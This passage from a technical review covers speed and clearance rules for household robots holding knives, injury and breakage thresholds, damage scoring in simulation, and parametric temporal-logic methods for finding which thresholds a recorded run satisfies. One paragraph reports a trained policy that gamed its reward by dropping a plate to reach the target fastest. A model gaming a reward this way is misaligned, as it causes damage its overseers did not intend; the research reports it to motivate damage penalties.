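| 3 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.37 | **−0.02** | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 | **−0.05** |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The run violates the fixed rule at second 4, as before. With the calculated clearance, it passes at second 4 but fails at second 3, when the person is nearest and the knife is slowest. The person is then 35 cm away, where the arm may move at no more than 0.20 m/s, and it is moving at 0.22 m/s. The fixed rule permits this speed because its limit is 0.35 m/s at every distance below 70 cm.

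The new rule's robustness is also more meaningful because both sides of the comparison are in metres, so the value no longer depends on the units chosen for speed. A robustness of −0.02 means the person was 2 cm too close for the knife's speed.

The table cautiously uses the knife's whole speed, where the formula uses only the robot's speed towards the person. But the table also leaves out the sensor terms, which could hide violations. If those terms came to 10 cm, seconds 2 and 4 would be violations too.

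An engineer can measure most of the remaining inputs, such as reaction time, braking and sensor error, so a dispute about the clearance becomes a dispute about those inputs. The formula is designed so that the robot stops before the person reaches it. This protects the person from a moving arm, but they can still walk into a stationary knife at 1.6 m/s.

### Limits on contact leave out knives

Installers can also let a robot touch people if the contact is gentle enough, an approach called power and force limiting. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard has an annex with force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It treats a hand trapped against a table differently from a hand that can recoil. The values began as pain thresholds in ISO/TS 15066. The annex is formally only guidance, but installers must measure the forces and pressures of contact.

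The limits do not cover knives. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* that the standard's data come from blunt impacts and do not extend to edged or pointed objects. The standard suggests making contact safer through measures such as rounding edges and enlarging or softening surfaces, but these would defeat the purpose of a knife. An engineer who wants a speed limit for a held blade therefore has to look at experiments.

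### Robot-held blades in silicone

In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (2011), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues had a robot drive sharp tools into a block of silicone and then into biological tissue. They used a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, a pair of scissors and a screwdriver, each glued into a rigid mounting so that it would not give on impact.

In the first silicone test, the robot moved the kitchen knife at 0.25 m/s towards a point 8 cm inside the block and did not react to the collision. The knife went in 35 mm, and the contact force reached 220 N. ISO 10218 recommended that speed at the time for robots working alongside people, and the 2025 edition keeps it as the maximum for the "reduced speed" function. The BERT 2 requirement uses the same limit, which may be sensible for a robot's empty hand but did not prevent deep penetration by the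 knife in this test.

A rough calculation suggests that the motors supplied most of the energy that pushed the knife in, because the robot was still driving toward its target. If the force rose evenly to 220 N over 35 mm, the push took about 3.9 joules. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg (the mass it presents at the point of contact) carries only 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s. Limiting the arm's speed does little to reduce the energy the motors add after contact, but it helps if the robot detects the contact and stops pushing.

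A robot may have time to react to a stab. According to Haddadin and colleagues, a blunt collision is over too fast for a realistic robot to soften by reacting, but it carries only a very limited risk at speeds up to 2 m/s if the person can recoil. A stab can kill, but it develops more slowly, so detection can limit it. Ignoring the resistance of the flesh, the distance a knife travels after contact is its speed times the robot's reaction time, plus the braking distance. At 0.25 m/s, the illustrative household arm, with its 0.1 s reaction time, would cover 41 mm. An arm that reacted in 4 ms and braked ten times harder would cover 2.6 mm.

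A safe knife speed, like a safe clearance, depends on the robot. A follow-up, *On making robots understand safety* (2012), proposes a program that calculates velocity bounds from the arm's inertia and speed and from the shape of whatever might hit the person. A formula with a fixed $v$ uses the same bound for every combination of these factors.

### Metal edges and pigs' feet

The experiments of Kirschner and colleagues come closer to giving usable numbers because they relate injury to energy. One pendulum carried a pig's front foot, or one of its small rear claws, to stand in for a human hand or finger. A second pendulum represented the robot, with an effective mass between about 1.4 and 9.5 kg, and struck the first at 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 m/s. Its tip held an aluminium wedge, an aluminium edge or the rim of a 1.6 mm sheet. The impacts were oblique, at 45 or 70 degrees, so the metal slid along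 the skin. The first pendulum could swing away, as a free arm would.

In 1,080 collisions, skin injuries began at 0.78 joules with the edge, 1.10 with the sheet and 2.68 with the wedge. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, so the speed that reaches each threshold depends on the effective mass.

| Striking shape | 1.5 kg | 4 kg | 9 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, 0.78 J | 1.02 m/s | 0.62 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
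| Sheet, 1.10 J | 1.21 m/s | 0.74 m/s | 0.49 m/s |
| Wedge, 2.68 J | 1.89 m/s | 1.16 m/s | 0.77 m/s |

Even these speeds are too high for a knife. The edge and wedge tested both had 90-degree angles, like the corner of a metal bar, and a sharpened blade concentrates the same energy on much less skin. Kirschner and colleagues stress that their thresholds apply only where the contact surface is comparable. Comparing their results with earlier tests, they also found that sliding contact allowed more than twice as much energy before injury than head-on impact did. A head-on limit is therefore less than about 70% of the speed in the table, or less than 0.30 m/s for the metal edge on a 9 kg arm.

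The figure for the edge is also less certain than its two decimal places imply. The lowest energy tested with the edge, using the lightest pendulum at the lowest speed, was about 0.72 joules. Injuries appeared close to that energy, so the true threshold could be lower. Kirschner and colleagues say that the edge needs more tests at lower energies. The use of pig skin adds some uncertainty too, though they expect human thresholds to be no higher.

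Both speeds in the knife rule, 0.35 and 0.45 m/s, are below the head-on estimate for the edge on a 1.5 kg arm and above the one for a 9 kg arm. The estimates are rough, but they imply that a rule with one $v$ for all robots will be much stricter for some than for others. For an actual kitchen knife, the tests give an upper limit that is too high and don't show that any lower speed is safe. No motor drove the pendulum, so the tests also leave out the continued pushing that drove Haddadin's knife into the silicone.

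### What a falling object brings to the floor

An object of mass $m$ dropped from height $h$ has speed $\sqrt{2gh}$ and kinetic energy $mgh$ just before impact, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². A 0.5 kg object dropped from 0.3 m lands at 2.4 m/s with 1.5 joules. From a 0.9 m kitchen counter, it lands at 4.2 m/s with 4.4 joules. The energy depends on mass but the speed does not, so an energy limit allows an empty jug to fall from higher than a full one, while a height limit is the same for both.

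Whether the object breaks depends on what happens next. Suppose that the floor and the object between them give way by a distance $\delta$ and bring the object evenly to rest. The force is then

$$F = mg\,\frac{h + \delta}{\delta}.$$

In the 0.3 m drop, the force is about 1,480 newtons if a tiled floor compresses by 1 mm and about 78 newtons if a thick rug compresses by 20 mm. The force differs by a factor of nearly 19 even though the height and energy are the same.

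The object affects the damage from a drop at least as much as the floor does. A steel pan survives a fall that would shatter a wineglass, and a plate that lands on its rim takes the whole force on a small area. A height limit strict enough to protect a wineglass above tiles would also stop the robot from dropping a sponge into the sink. A rule's author could set a separate limit for each object and surface, but estimating the damage might then be simpler.

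### Scoring damage instead of height

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, do roughly this for simulated household tasks. Each object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever the forces on it are too large. At each physics step, their program splits the contact forces on an object into a part along its acceleration, $F_\parallel$, which is large in an impact, and a part across it, $F_\perp$, which is large when something squeezes or presses. The load and the damage are

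$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp, \qquad d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - E,\ 0).$$

$E$ is the load the object can bear without harm, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage builds up above that load. The health of an object with several parts is the health of its worst part. One of the two simulators uses similar formulas for heat and spilled liquid.

In the experiments on learning from demonstrations, a task counts as safely completed only if every object's health stays above 95. That allows a loss of almost 5 points, and the load that uses it up in one step varies a lot between objects:

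| Object | Load threshold $E$ | Damage rate $\Lambda$ | Load that costs 5 points in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 15 | 100 | 15.05 |
| Bottle of beer | 15 | 100 | 15.05 |
| Vase | 30 | 10 | 30.5 |
| Plate | 50 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Coffee cup | 150 | 1 | 155 |

If the loads are in newtons, the 0.3 m drop onto the rug would destroy a 0.5 kg plate, because 78 N is well above 50 N. A coffee cup of the same weight would be unharmed. On the tiles, both would lose all their health in one step. The drop height is the same in each case, so no height limit could separate them.

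Damage scores can also reveal unsafe behaviour that a success rate doesn't measure. Balaji and colleagues trained a policy to place a plate on a counter and rewarded it only for getting the plate to its target. It learned to drop the plate because that was the quickest way to get it there. When they added a penalty for damage, the policy put the plate down gently, and safe completions rose from almost none to more than 80%. They also tested NVIDIA's GR00T, a vision-language-action model, which opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without causing any damage in only 4%.

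A damage score allows a very short STL rule, "health is always above 95", with the same constant for every object. Peng and colleagues class OopsieVerse as having no formal specifications, but its damage score provides the signal for one. However, this approach moves the constants into the damage model, which has four per object. Balaji and colleagues set them by hand, say that no single set of values is right for all objects, and invite users to make objects more or less fragile. Some of their values are hard to explain. A beer bottle has the same load threshold as a wineglass, while a wine bottle's threshold is more than three times as high.

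The formula also contains no time step. An object under a steady load slightly above its threshold loses the same amount of health at every step, so doubling the simulator's steps per second doubles the damage over the same period. SafeManip's frame counts have a similar problem.

Approximate values may still be good enough for training. Balaji and colleagues moved two policies for each of two tasks from simulation to a real arm and judged by eye whether each run was unsafe, for instance because it toppled something fragile or spilled water on a laptop. Policies trained without damage feedback were unsafe in 75% of runs, compared with 15% for those trained on demonstrations with little damage. With 20 runs per training method, a difference this large is probably real. The result supports using damage scores to steer a policy away from rough handling, but it does not show that a wineglass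 breaks at 15 newtons, which a pass-or-fail verdict on a particular drop would need.

### How much harm to accept, and in whose home

Better measurements would narrow most of these ranges but would not determine how much harm is acceptable. Kirschner and colleagues sort injuries into classes from S0 (no visible injury) to S4 (fatal). Following current standards, they set their thresholds on the assumption that even a paper cut is unacceptable. They add that this assumption could change if roboticists came to tolerate superficial cuts in unlikely accidents.

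The constant depends heavily on how severe an injury it is meant to prevent. In the 70-degree impacts, injuries that need first aid began at 0.78 joules and those that need a doctor at 3.78 joules, although the second figure is based on only a handful of tendon injuries. For a 4 kg arm, using the higher limit would raise the permitted speed from 0.62 to 1.37 m/s.

Whoever sets an energy limit must also decide how likely an injury may be, which the data alone cannot settle. The collisions that caused no injury at 70 degrees had a median energy of 4.71 joules, six times the energy at which injuries began. There is no gap between harmless and harmful energies, just as Huang and colleagues found none in their contact durations. A limit at the lowest harmful energy therefore forbids many harmless collisions, and any higher limit allows some cuts. The data can show how many cuts a higher limit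 would allow.

The factory numbers were also never meant for homes. Hartmann and colleagues list domestic settings, consumer products and service robots that deal with the public among the exclusions from the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. ISO 13482, which the trade publication The Robot Report dates to 2014, covers robots that assist people, and its scope is closer to what a household needs. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) says the standard addresses hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, under intended or reasonably foreseeable use. That scope does not specify how fast a robot may move a knife near a person or a pet.

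Thresholds are hardest to set for children. A child's face may be at the height of an adult's forearm, so the same knife path threatens a different part of the body. It is also unclear whether the injury thresholds should be higher or lower for children. Kirschner and colleagues saw more injuries when the struck limb was heavier, which suggests that a child's lighter arm would be injured less, but their tests did not measure how easily a child's skin cuts.

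The clearance formula can at least be recalculated for a child. If the child runs at 3 m/s, the illustrative arm moving at 0.35 m/s needs 0.89 m of clearance instead of 0.51 m, not counting the sensor terms. In a small kitchen, a robot that kept this distance could do very little while the child was there. The household would have to decide whether the robot should stop work or be allowed closer.

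## Which thresholds a recorded run satisfies

An evaluator who can't decide on a threshold can leave it blank and ask which values a recorded run satisfies. For the knife run, the answer is a set of pairs of distances and speed limits. A household that later settles on 0.75 m and 0.40 m/s can look up that pair and see that the run passes, without rechecking it.

### Templates and validity domains

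Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, introduced parametric signal temporal logic (PSTL) for this kind of question. A PSTL formula, or template, is an STL formula in which names stand in for some of the numbers. These names can replace limits on signals (magnitude parameters) and time bounds (timing parameters). If $c$ and $v$ stay open and "always" covers the five seconds of the recording, the knife rule becomes

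$$\varphi(c, v) \;=\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\big((\text{held} \wedge d < c) \rightarrow s \le v\big).$$

A valuation assigns a number to every parameter, which turns the template back into an ordinary STL formula. The valuation $c = 0.70$, $v = 0.35$ gives the rule that the six-sample run violated, and $c = 0.70$, $v = 0.45$ gives the one it passed. The validity domain of a template for a trace $x$ is the set of all valuations that the trace satisfies:

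$$D(x, \varphi) \;=\; \{(c, v) : x \text{ satisfies } \varphi(c, v)\}.$$

Asarin and colleagues wanted to find a short temporal formula that describes observed data, for instance in biology, rather than to judge a robot. Their data contain no examples of impossible behaviour, so a loose formula always fits. They therefore look for the tightest values that the traces still satisfy. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) gives the extreme example that a car cannot go faster than light, which is true but too loose to be worth finding.

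The tightest values describe what the robot did, which may have been dangerous. If a robot swings a knife past someone's face at 2 m/s, the tightest speed limit the run satisfies is 2 m/s. A validity domain is still useful for safety because it separates measuring the run from deciding what is acceptable.

### The staircase of the knife run

For the knife rule, one can work out the validity domain by hand. Choose a value of $c$ and pick out the samples at which the person is nearer than $c$. The run passes if $v$ is at least the highest speed among those samples, so the smallest passing speed limit is

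$$V(c) \;=\; \max\{\,s(t) : d(t) < c\,\}.$$

At $c = 0.70$, the person counts as near at seconds 2, 3 and 4, when the knife moves at 0.30, 0.22 and 0.40 m/s. The smallest speed limit the run satisfies is 0.40 m/s. When $c$ is above 0.80, the sample at second 1 also counts and raises that limit to 0.45 m/s.

| $c$ (m) | Smallest passing $v$ (m/s) | Sample that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.35 | any $v$ passes | none |
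| above 0.35, up to 0.50 | 0.22 | second 3 |
| above 0.50, up to 0.60 | 0.30 | second 2 |
| above 0.60, up to 0.80 | 0.40 | second 4 |
| above 0.80, up to 1.00 | 0.45 | second 1 |
| above 1.00, up to 1.20 | 0.55 | second 5 |
| above 1.20 | 0.60 | second 0 |

These values form a staircase that climbs to the right when plotted with $c$ on the horizontal axis and $v$ on the vertical axis. The run satisfies every pair on or above the staircase and violates every pair below it. All six samples produce a step because the knife was always faster when the person was further away. A seventh sample with the person at 0.90 m and the knife at 0.20 m/s would not change the staircase, because faster samples at shorter distances already set a higher limit.

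The corners of the staircase are the strictest rules that the run satisfies. They are at $(c, v)$ = (0.50, 0.22), (0.60, 0.30), (0.80, 0.40), (1.00, 0.45) and (1.20, 0.55). Raising $c$ or lowering $v$ from any corner gives a rule that the run violates. The two ends of the staircase show that the person was never nearer than 0.35 m and that the knife never exceeded 0.60 m/s. Any other pair that passes is a looser version of one of these rules. Engineers call such a set of best trade-offs a Pareto front.

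At distance thresholds below 0.35 m, which include the BERT 2 constants, the run passes without testing the rule. The validity domain does not distinguish these passes from others, so it helps to report the shortest distance in the run along with the staircase.

The steps also depend on treating the trace as six separate moments. Asarin and colleagues instead connect neighbouring samples with straight lines, which turns most of the steps into slopes. At $c = 0.70$, this raises the smallest passing limit from 0.40 to about 0.44 m/s, because the knife speeds up between seconds 4 and 5. With 20 readings per second, the steps would be roughly 20 times smaller, and connecting the samples would make much less difference.

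A set of runs satisfies a pair of thresholds only if each run does, so its validity domain is the overlap of the individual domains. Suppose that in a second run the knife moves at a steady 0.33 m/s and the person never comes nearer than 0.45 m. For values of $c$ above 0.45 m and up to 0.60 m, both runs satisfy the thresholds only if the speed limit is at least 0.33 m/s. Everywhere else, the first run's staircase still applies. More runs can only shrink the validity domain or leave it unchanged, and an unrecorded run might shrink it a lot. Hoxha and colleagues extend the analysis from recorded traces to everything a system might do, which requires searching for new behaviour.

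### Polarity

The staircase never turns back down, because raising $v$ can only make the run more likely to pass and raising $c$ can only make it less likely. Asarin and colleagues call this property polarity. A parameter has positive polarity if raising it makes the formula easier to satisfy, and negative polarity if raising it makes the formula harder to satisfy. A template is monotone if each parameter has a fixed polarity across all traces.

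One can usually read the polarity off the formula. Ergurtuna and Aydin Gol (2019), in *An Efficient Formula Synthesis Method with Past Signal Temporal Logic*, tabulate it for operators that look back in time, and the same pattern holds for operators that look forward:

| Part of the formula | Effect of raising $p$ |
|---|---|
| $x < p$ | easier |
| $x > p$ | harder |
| "always", with the window ending at $p$ | harder |
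| "always", with the window starting at $p$ | easier |
| "eventually", with the window ending at $p$ | easier |
| "eventually", with the window starting at $p$ | harder |

Each "not" around a parameter reverses the effect of raising it. Written without its arrow, the knife rule is "not (held and $d < c$), or $s \le v$". Raising $c$ makes $d < c$ easier to satisfy, which makes the whole rule harder to satisfy because of the "not". Raising $v$ makes the rule easier to satisfy because there is no "not" around $s \le v$. Ergurtuna and Aydin Gol note that a parameter that appears only once in a formula always has a fixed polarity.

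Because of monotonicity, one check determines the result for many pairs. The run passes at $c = 0.80$, $v = 0.40$, so it also passes wherever $c$ is smaller or equal and $v$ is larger or equal. Its failure at $c = 0.70$, $v = 0.35$ likewise rules out every pair with a larger $c$ and a smaller $v$. The validity domain therefore can't contain holes, and no separate region of passing values can lie below the staircase.

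Time bounds work the same way. Lengthening the grace period in the more lenient knife rule makes the rule easier to satisfy, while raising the end time $T$ of "always" makes it harder. The table shows how each change affects the smallest speed limit that the run satisfies, calculated from the six samples alone, with any window that extends past the end of the recording cut off there.

| $c$ (m) | Original rule | One-second grace period | First three seconds only |
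|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.35, up to 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| above 0.50, up to 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| above 0.60, up to 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| above 0.80, up to 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| above 1.00, up to 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| above 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Both changes loosen the rule, so neither can raise the limit. A grace period longer than one second makes no further difference in this run, because the knife is still speeding up when the recording ends. If the grace period is a third parameter, each of its values has its own staircase, and together the staircases form a surface in three dimensions. Making $T$ a parameter too adds a fourth dimension, which a program can handle in the same way.

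### When one robustness value is enough

If a formula has only one threshold, its robustness may already give the boundary. For the rule "the speed is always at most $v$", the robustness of the knife run is

$$\rho \;=\; \min_t\,\big(v - s(t)\big) \;=\; v - 0.60.$$

At $v = 0.35$ this is −0.25, so the limit must rise by 0.25 to reach the boundary at 0.60. One evaluation at any $v$ is enough to find the boundary. Whether the boundary value itself passes depends on whether the inequality is strict. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) gives an example in which "always $x < c$" holds for every $c$ above the boundary of 1 but not for $c = 1$.

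With two thresholds in different units, the robustness gives less information. If one lowers $c$ by some amount $r$ and raises $v$ by the same amount, both terms of the knife rule's robustness grow by $r$, so

$$\rho(c - r,\ v + r) \;=\; \rho(c, v) + r.$$

A negative robustness therefore gives the amount by which both thresholds must be loosened together to reach the boundary. At $c = 0.70$, $v = 0.35$ the robustness is −0.05, and loosening both by 0.05 reaches the boundary at 0.65 m and 0.40 m/s. With the speed in millimetres per second, the robustness was −0.10, and loosening both numbers by 0.10 reaches it at 0.60 m and 350.1 mm/s. Both points are on the staircase, and which one the calculation finds depends only on the choice of units.

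The robustness also does not show how far either threshold would have to move alone for the run to pass. At $c = 0.70$ m and $v = 0.20$ m/s, the robustness is −0.10, but making the run pass by changing only one threshold would require raising $v$ by 0.20 m/s or lowering $c$ by 0.35 m.

Jin and colleagues use a simulated car that should stay at or below 120 miles per hour and 4,500 revolutions per minute. The robustness is the smaller of the two margins. If a drive peaks at 150 mph and 4,600 rpm, the robustness is −100, which is the engine margin and doesn't show that the car was also 30 mph too fast. Recording the two peaks separately solves this. The validity domain then has a single corner at 150 mph and 4,600 rpm. Separate peaks don't work for the knife rule, because the speed that matters depends on the distance that counts as near.

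### Binary search for one threshold

A more general method needs only a monitor that returns pass or fail. Suppose $c$ stays at 0.70 m and an evaluator wants the smallest passing $v$ between 0 and 2 m/s, to within 0.01 m/s. Checking every hundredth would take about 200 evaluations, but binary search takes eight because each evaluation halves the range.

The evaluator first confirms that the run fails at 0 and passes at 2. If it failed at both, it would satisfy no limit in the range, and if it passed at both, even the strictest limit would be too loose to be informative. The evaluator then tests the midpoint of the remaining range. If the run passes, the boundary is at or below the tested value; otherwise, it is above.

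| Evaluation | $v$ tested | Verdict | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | pass | 0 to 1.0000 |
| 2 | 0.5000 | pass | 0 to 0.5000 |
| 3 | 0.2500 | fail | 0.2500 to 0.5000 |
| 4 | 0.3750 | fail | 0.3750 to 0.5000 |
| 5 | 0.4375 | pass | 0.3750 to 0.4375 |
| 6 | 0.4063 | pass | 0.3750 to 0.4063 |
| 7 | 0.3906 | fail | 0.3906 to 0.4063 |
| 8 | 0.3984 | fail | 0.3984 to 0.4063 |

The remaining range is less than 0.008 m/s wide and contains the true value of 0.40. The program should return the upper end, 0.4063, because the run definitely passes at that threshold. Narrowing the range tenfold takes only about three more evaluations.

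The search relies on monotonicity. Without it, a failure at 0.25 would not imply a failure at 0.10, and the program could discard the half of the range that contains the answer.

For the knife rule, sorting the samples by distance gives the whole staircase directly, so binary search isn't necessary. The search is useful when a formula nests several time windows and has no such shortcut. It also works with any existing monitor.

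### One point on the boundary

When a template has several parameters, finding a single point on the boundary takes the least computation. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, FindParam, begins with one valuation that passes and one that fails, which for a monotone template are at opposite corners of the allowed ranges. Starting from the loosest values, it tightens the first parameter by binary search as far as it can while the trace still satisfies the formula. It then fixes that value and moves on to the next parameter, in an order the user chooses.

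In *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016) describe the same procedure and show that the number of evaluations it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, so two parameters that each need eight evaluations need 16 together. They use the resulting points to group similar traces.

However, the result depends on which parameter the search tightens first. For the knife run, let $c$ range from 0 to 1.5 m and $v$ from 0 to 1 m/s. If the search tightens $c$ first, $v$ is still at its loosest value, 1 m/s, so $c$ rises to 1.5 m. The search for $v$ then stops at 0.60 m/s, and the result gives only the knife's top speed. If the search tightens $v$ first, $c$ is still 0, so nobody counts as near and $v$ drops to 0. Then $c$ rises to 0.35 m, and the result gives only the person's closest approach. Neither order finds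 any of the five corners in between, which show how the robot traded speed against distance.

Jin and colleagues saw a similarly large effect with their simulated car, in an experiment where they also searched for new drives. Their template is the requirement that the car cannot reach 100 mph within a given time while staying below a given engine speed, and both the time and the engine speed are parameters. They got 12.2 seconds and 4,997 rpm when they gave priority to the time, and 49.9 seconds and about 3,273 rpm when they gave priority to the engine speed. Either result alone gives a very incomplete idea of what the car can do.

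*Time Series Learning using Monotonic Logical Properties* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2018) points out that it isn't obvious how to choose a good order in advance. One alternative is to find the boundary point with the lowest weighted sum of the parameters. But choosing the weights means deciding how many metres per second count as equal to one metre, which brings back the problem of units. For a safety rule with only two or three parameters, computing the whole boundary is usually better.

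### The whole boundary

Monotonicity makes this affordable too. Take the same ranges for $c$ and $v$ as a rectangle. Its loosest corner is at $c = 0$, $v = 1$ and its strictest is at $c = 1.5$, $v = 0$. One way to proceed is as follows:

1. Run a binary search along the diagonal between the two corners. For the knife run, the verdict changes at $c = 0.825$, $v = 0.45$.
2. Mark every pair at least as loose as this point as passing and every pair stricter in both thresholds as failing. This settles about 30% of the rectangle as passing and 20% as failing.
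3. Repeat on each of the two smaller rectangles that are left. One contains the pairs with lower $c$ and lower $v$, and the other those with higher $c$ and higher $v$.
4. Stop when the unsettled area is small enough.

Two more diagonal searches find points at about 0.42 m and 0.22 m/s, and at about 1.32 m and 0.60 m/s. Only 22% of the original rectangle is then unsettled. Each diagonal search settles at least half of its rectangle, and the area that the approximation gets wrong can be no larger than the unsettled area. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, call the unsettled area the uncertainty region.

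With three parameters, the point where the verdict changes splits a box into eight smaller boxes. Only two of these are settled, and together they may hold as little as a quarter of the volume. With four parameters, 14 of the 16 smaller boxes remain unsettled, and the two settled ones may hold as little as an eighth of the volume.

Asarin and colleagues used an algorithm that chooses its tests more selectively. Legriel, Le Guernic and colleagues designed it in *Approximating the Pareto Front of Multi-criteria Optimization Problems* for trade-offs such as that between a computer's energy use and its running time. The algorithm keeps lists of the points that passed and the points that failed. The failures rule out part of the space, and the edge of that part has notches, known as knee points, where an undiscovered boundary point could be furthest from every known pass. The algorithm finds the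 notch with the largest gap to its nearest pass and tests the point halfway across. A pass halves the gap, while a failure removes the notch and may create smaller ones. The error is never larger than the largest remaining gap, so a user who stops early still knows how accurate the result is.

Legriel and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated boundaries. The table compares the average number of tests with the number of points in a full grid, for errors of 5% and 2.5% of each parameter's range.

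| Parameters | Grid, 5% | Average tests, 5% | Grid, 2.5% | Average tests, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 11 | 1,600 | 36 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 124 | 64,000 | 813 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 1,091 | 2,560,000 | 11,560 |

The savings are large, but at 5% each additional parameter still multiplies the number of tests by roughly ten. Legriel and colleagues show that describing some boundaries to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes about $(1/\varepsilon)^{n-1}$ points for $n$ parameters, so no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth entirely. The hardest boundaries slope diagonally across the space, while those that run nearly parallel to the axes, such as the staircase with six steps, need few points.

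Running thousands of tests on a recorded run is practical because none of them needs a new simulation. The monitor reads the same stored trace each time, and Asarin and colleagues note that the time per test grows only in proportion to the length of the trace. Jin and colleagues' tool, Breach, took between 0.02 and 0.05 seconds to evaluate a formula on one of their simulated drives. At that rate, 11,560 tests take between four and ten minutes. Thousands of rollouts with four parameters would take weeks on a single processor, but the rollouts are independent, so many processors can share the work.

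Evaluators can use existing software instead of writing such a program. *Learning Pareto Front From Membership Queries* presents an algorithm that likewise generalises binary search to several dimensions, along with a free Python library. *Mining of Extended Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with ParetoLib 2.0* (Mambakam, Requeno Jarabo and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python tool that monitors traces and mines parameters.

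### Exact boundaries

One can also compute the boundary exactly. Asarin and colleagues prove that if straight lines connect the samples, the validity domain of any PSTL formula is semilinear, meaning that one can write it with "and", "or", "not" and linear inequalities in the parameters. Their program first writes these inequalities for the smallest parts of the formula, one set for each interval between two samples. "Always" and "eventually" add the phrases "at every time" and "at some time", which standard algebra can replace with inequalities that do not involve time.

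The difficulty is how many inequalities this produces. Asarin and colleagues tried it on a common requirement for control systems:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(x \ge p \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,s_2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,s_1]}(x < p)\big).$$

The formula requires that whenever the signal reaches $p$, it drops below $p$ again within $s_2$ seconds and then stays there for $s_1$ seconds. The calculation took 3 seconds with 8 samples and 84 seconds with 16, when the answer contained 37,709 inequalities. With 32 samples, it had not finished after 10 minutes. SafeManip's simulators run at 20 frames per second, so 32 samples cover only 1.6 seconds of robot motion. The search method approximated the boundary for the same formula using all 1,024 samples of the signal.

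These timings are a poor guide to what exact methods can do, since Asarin and colleagues used a general algebra program without adapting it to the problem. In *Efficient parametric identification for STL*, Bakhirkin, Ferrere and Maler (2018) replaced that program with a procedure that works through the formula part by part, much as a monitor calculates robustness. The procedure tracks how the set of valid parameter values changes over time, rather than a single number. They report that it can work well in practice.

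For most robot rules, though, knowing the boundary to a tenth of a millimetre per second adds little, because sensor errors and the gaps between frames already make the trace imprecise. An exact answer is more useful for proving something about the boundary itself or combining it with other constraints.

### Templates that are not monotone

The methods based on search fail if raising a parameter can both help and hurt. This usually happens when one number does two jobs. Suppose that a rule's author adapts the drivers' two-second rule to the knife. Whenever a person is nearer than $c$, the knife must move slowly enough to take at least two seconds to cover the distance $c$:

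$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\big((\text{held} \wedge d < c) \rightarrow s \le c/2\big).$$

Raising $c$ makes more samples count as near, which is stricter, but it also raises the speed limit, which is looser. The verdict on the knife run changes ten times as $c$ grows:

| $c$ (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| up to 0.35 | pass |
| between 0.35 and 0.44 | fail |
| 0.44 to 0.50 | pass |
| between 0.50 and 0.60 | fail |
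| exactly 0.60 | pass |
| between 0.60 and 0.80 | fail |
| exactly 0.80 | pass |
| between 0.80 and 0.90 | fail |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | pass |
| between 1.00 and 1.10 | fail |
| 1.10 and above | pass |

The run passes at 0 and 2 m but fails at 0.70 m, where the speed limit is 0.35 m/s. These are the constants in the original rule, which the run violated. A search between 0 and 2 m would begin by checking the two ends, so a program that assumed monotonicity would wrongly report that the run passes everywhere in between.

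The fix is to give the number a different name in each place it appears. Replacing $c/2$ with $v$ gives the original knife template, which is monotone. The two-second rule corresponds to the line $v = c/2$ on the graph, and the run passes wherever this line is on or above the staircase. Both the line and the staircase rise to the right, so they can cross many times.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make the same repair to a template for a signal that is at or below a level $h$ and then at or above it within $w$ seconds:

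$$\mathbf{F}\big(x \le h \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,w]}(x \ge h)\big).$$

If the signal is always 0, the formula holds at $h = 0$ but fails at $h = -1$, because the signal is never that low, and at $h = 1$, because the signal is never that high. If $h$ is replaced by $h_1$ in the first comparison and $h_2$ in the second, raising $h_1$ always makes the formula easier to satisfy and raising $h_2$ always makes it harder.

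The repair adds a parameter, and therefore a dimension, to the search. A single boundary point is also no longer enough, because the point that FindParam returns will usually have different values for $h_1$ and $h_2$, which doesn't correspond to any version of the original rule. One needs the part of the boundary near the line $h_1 = h_2$.

A parameter can appear more than once without causing problems. In the control-system requirement, $p$ appears twice, and raising it makes the requirement easier to satisfy in both places, because the signal reaches $p$ less often and stays below $p$ more easily. A rule that each parameter may appear only once would exclude this template, but checking the polarity of each appearance shows that it is acceptable.

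Even that check misses some monotone templates. Jin and colleagues give the example

$$\mathbf{G}_{[\tau,\,\tau+1]}\big(x \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{(0,\infty)}(x < 3)\big),$$

in which $\tau$ sets both the start and the end of the window. The table of polarities gives opposite answers for the two ends. In fact, moving the window later can only make the formula harder to satisfy, since a later drop below 3 also serves every earlier moment. Jin and colleagues proved this automatically by giving the question to Z3, a program that looks for values that satisfy logical and arithmetical constraints. It took about a tenth of a second. They also prove that no algorithm can decide monotonicity for every PSTL template, so a program of this kind will sometimes fail to give an answer.

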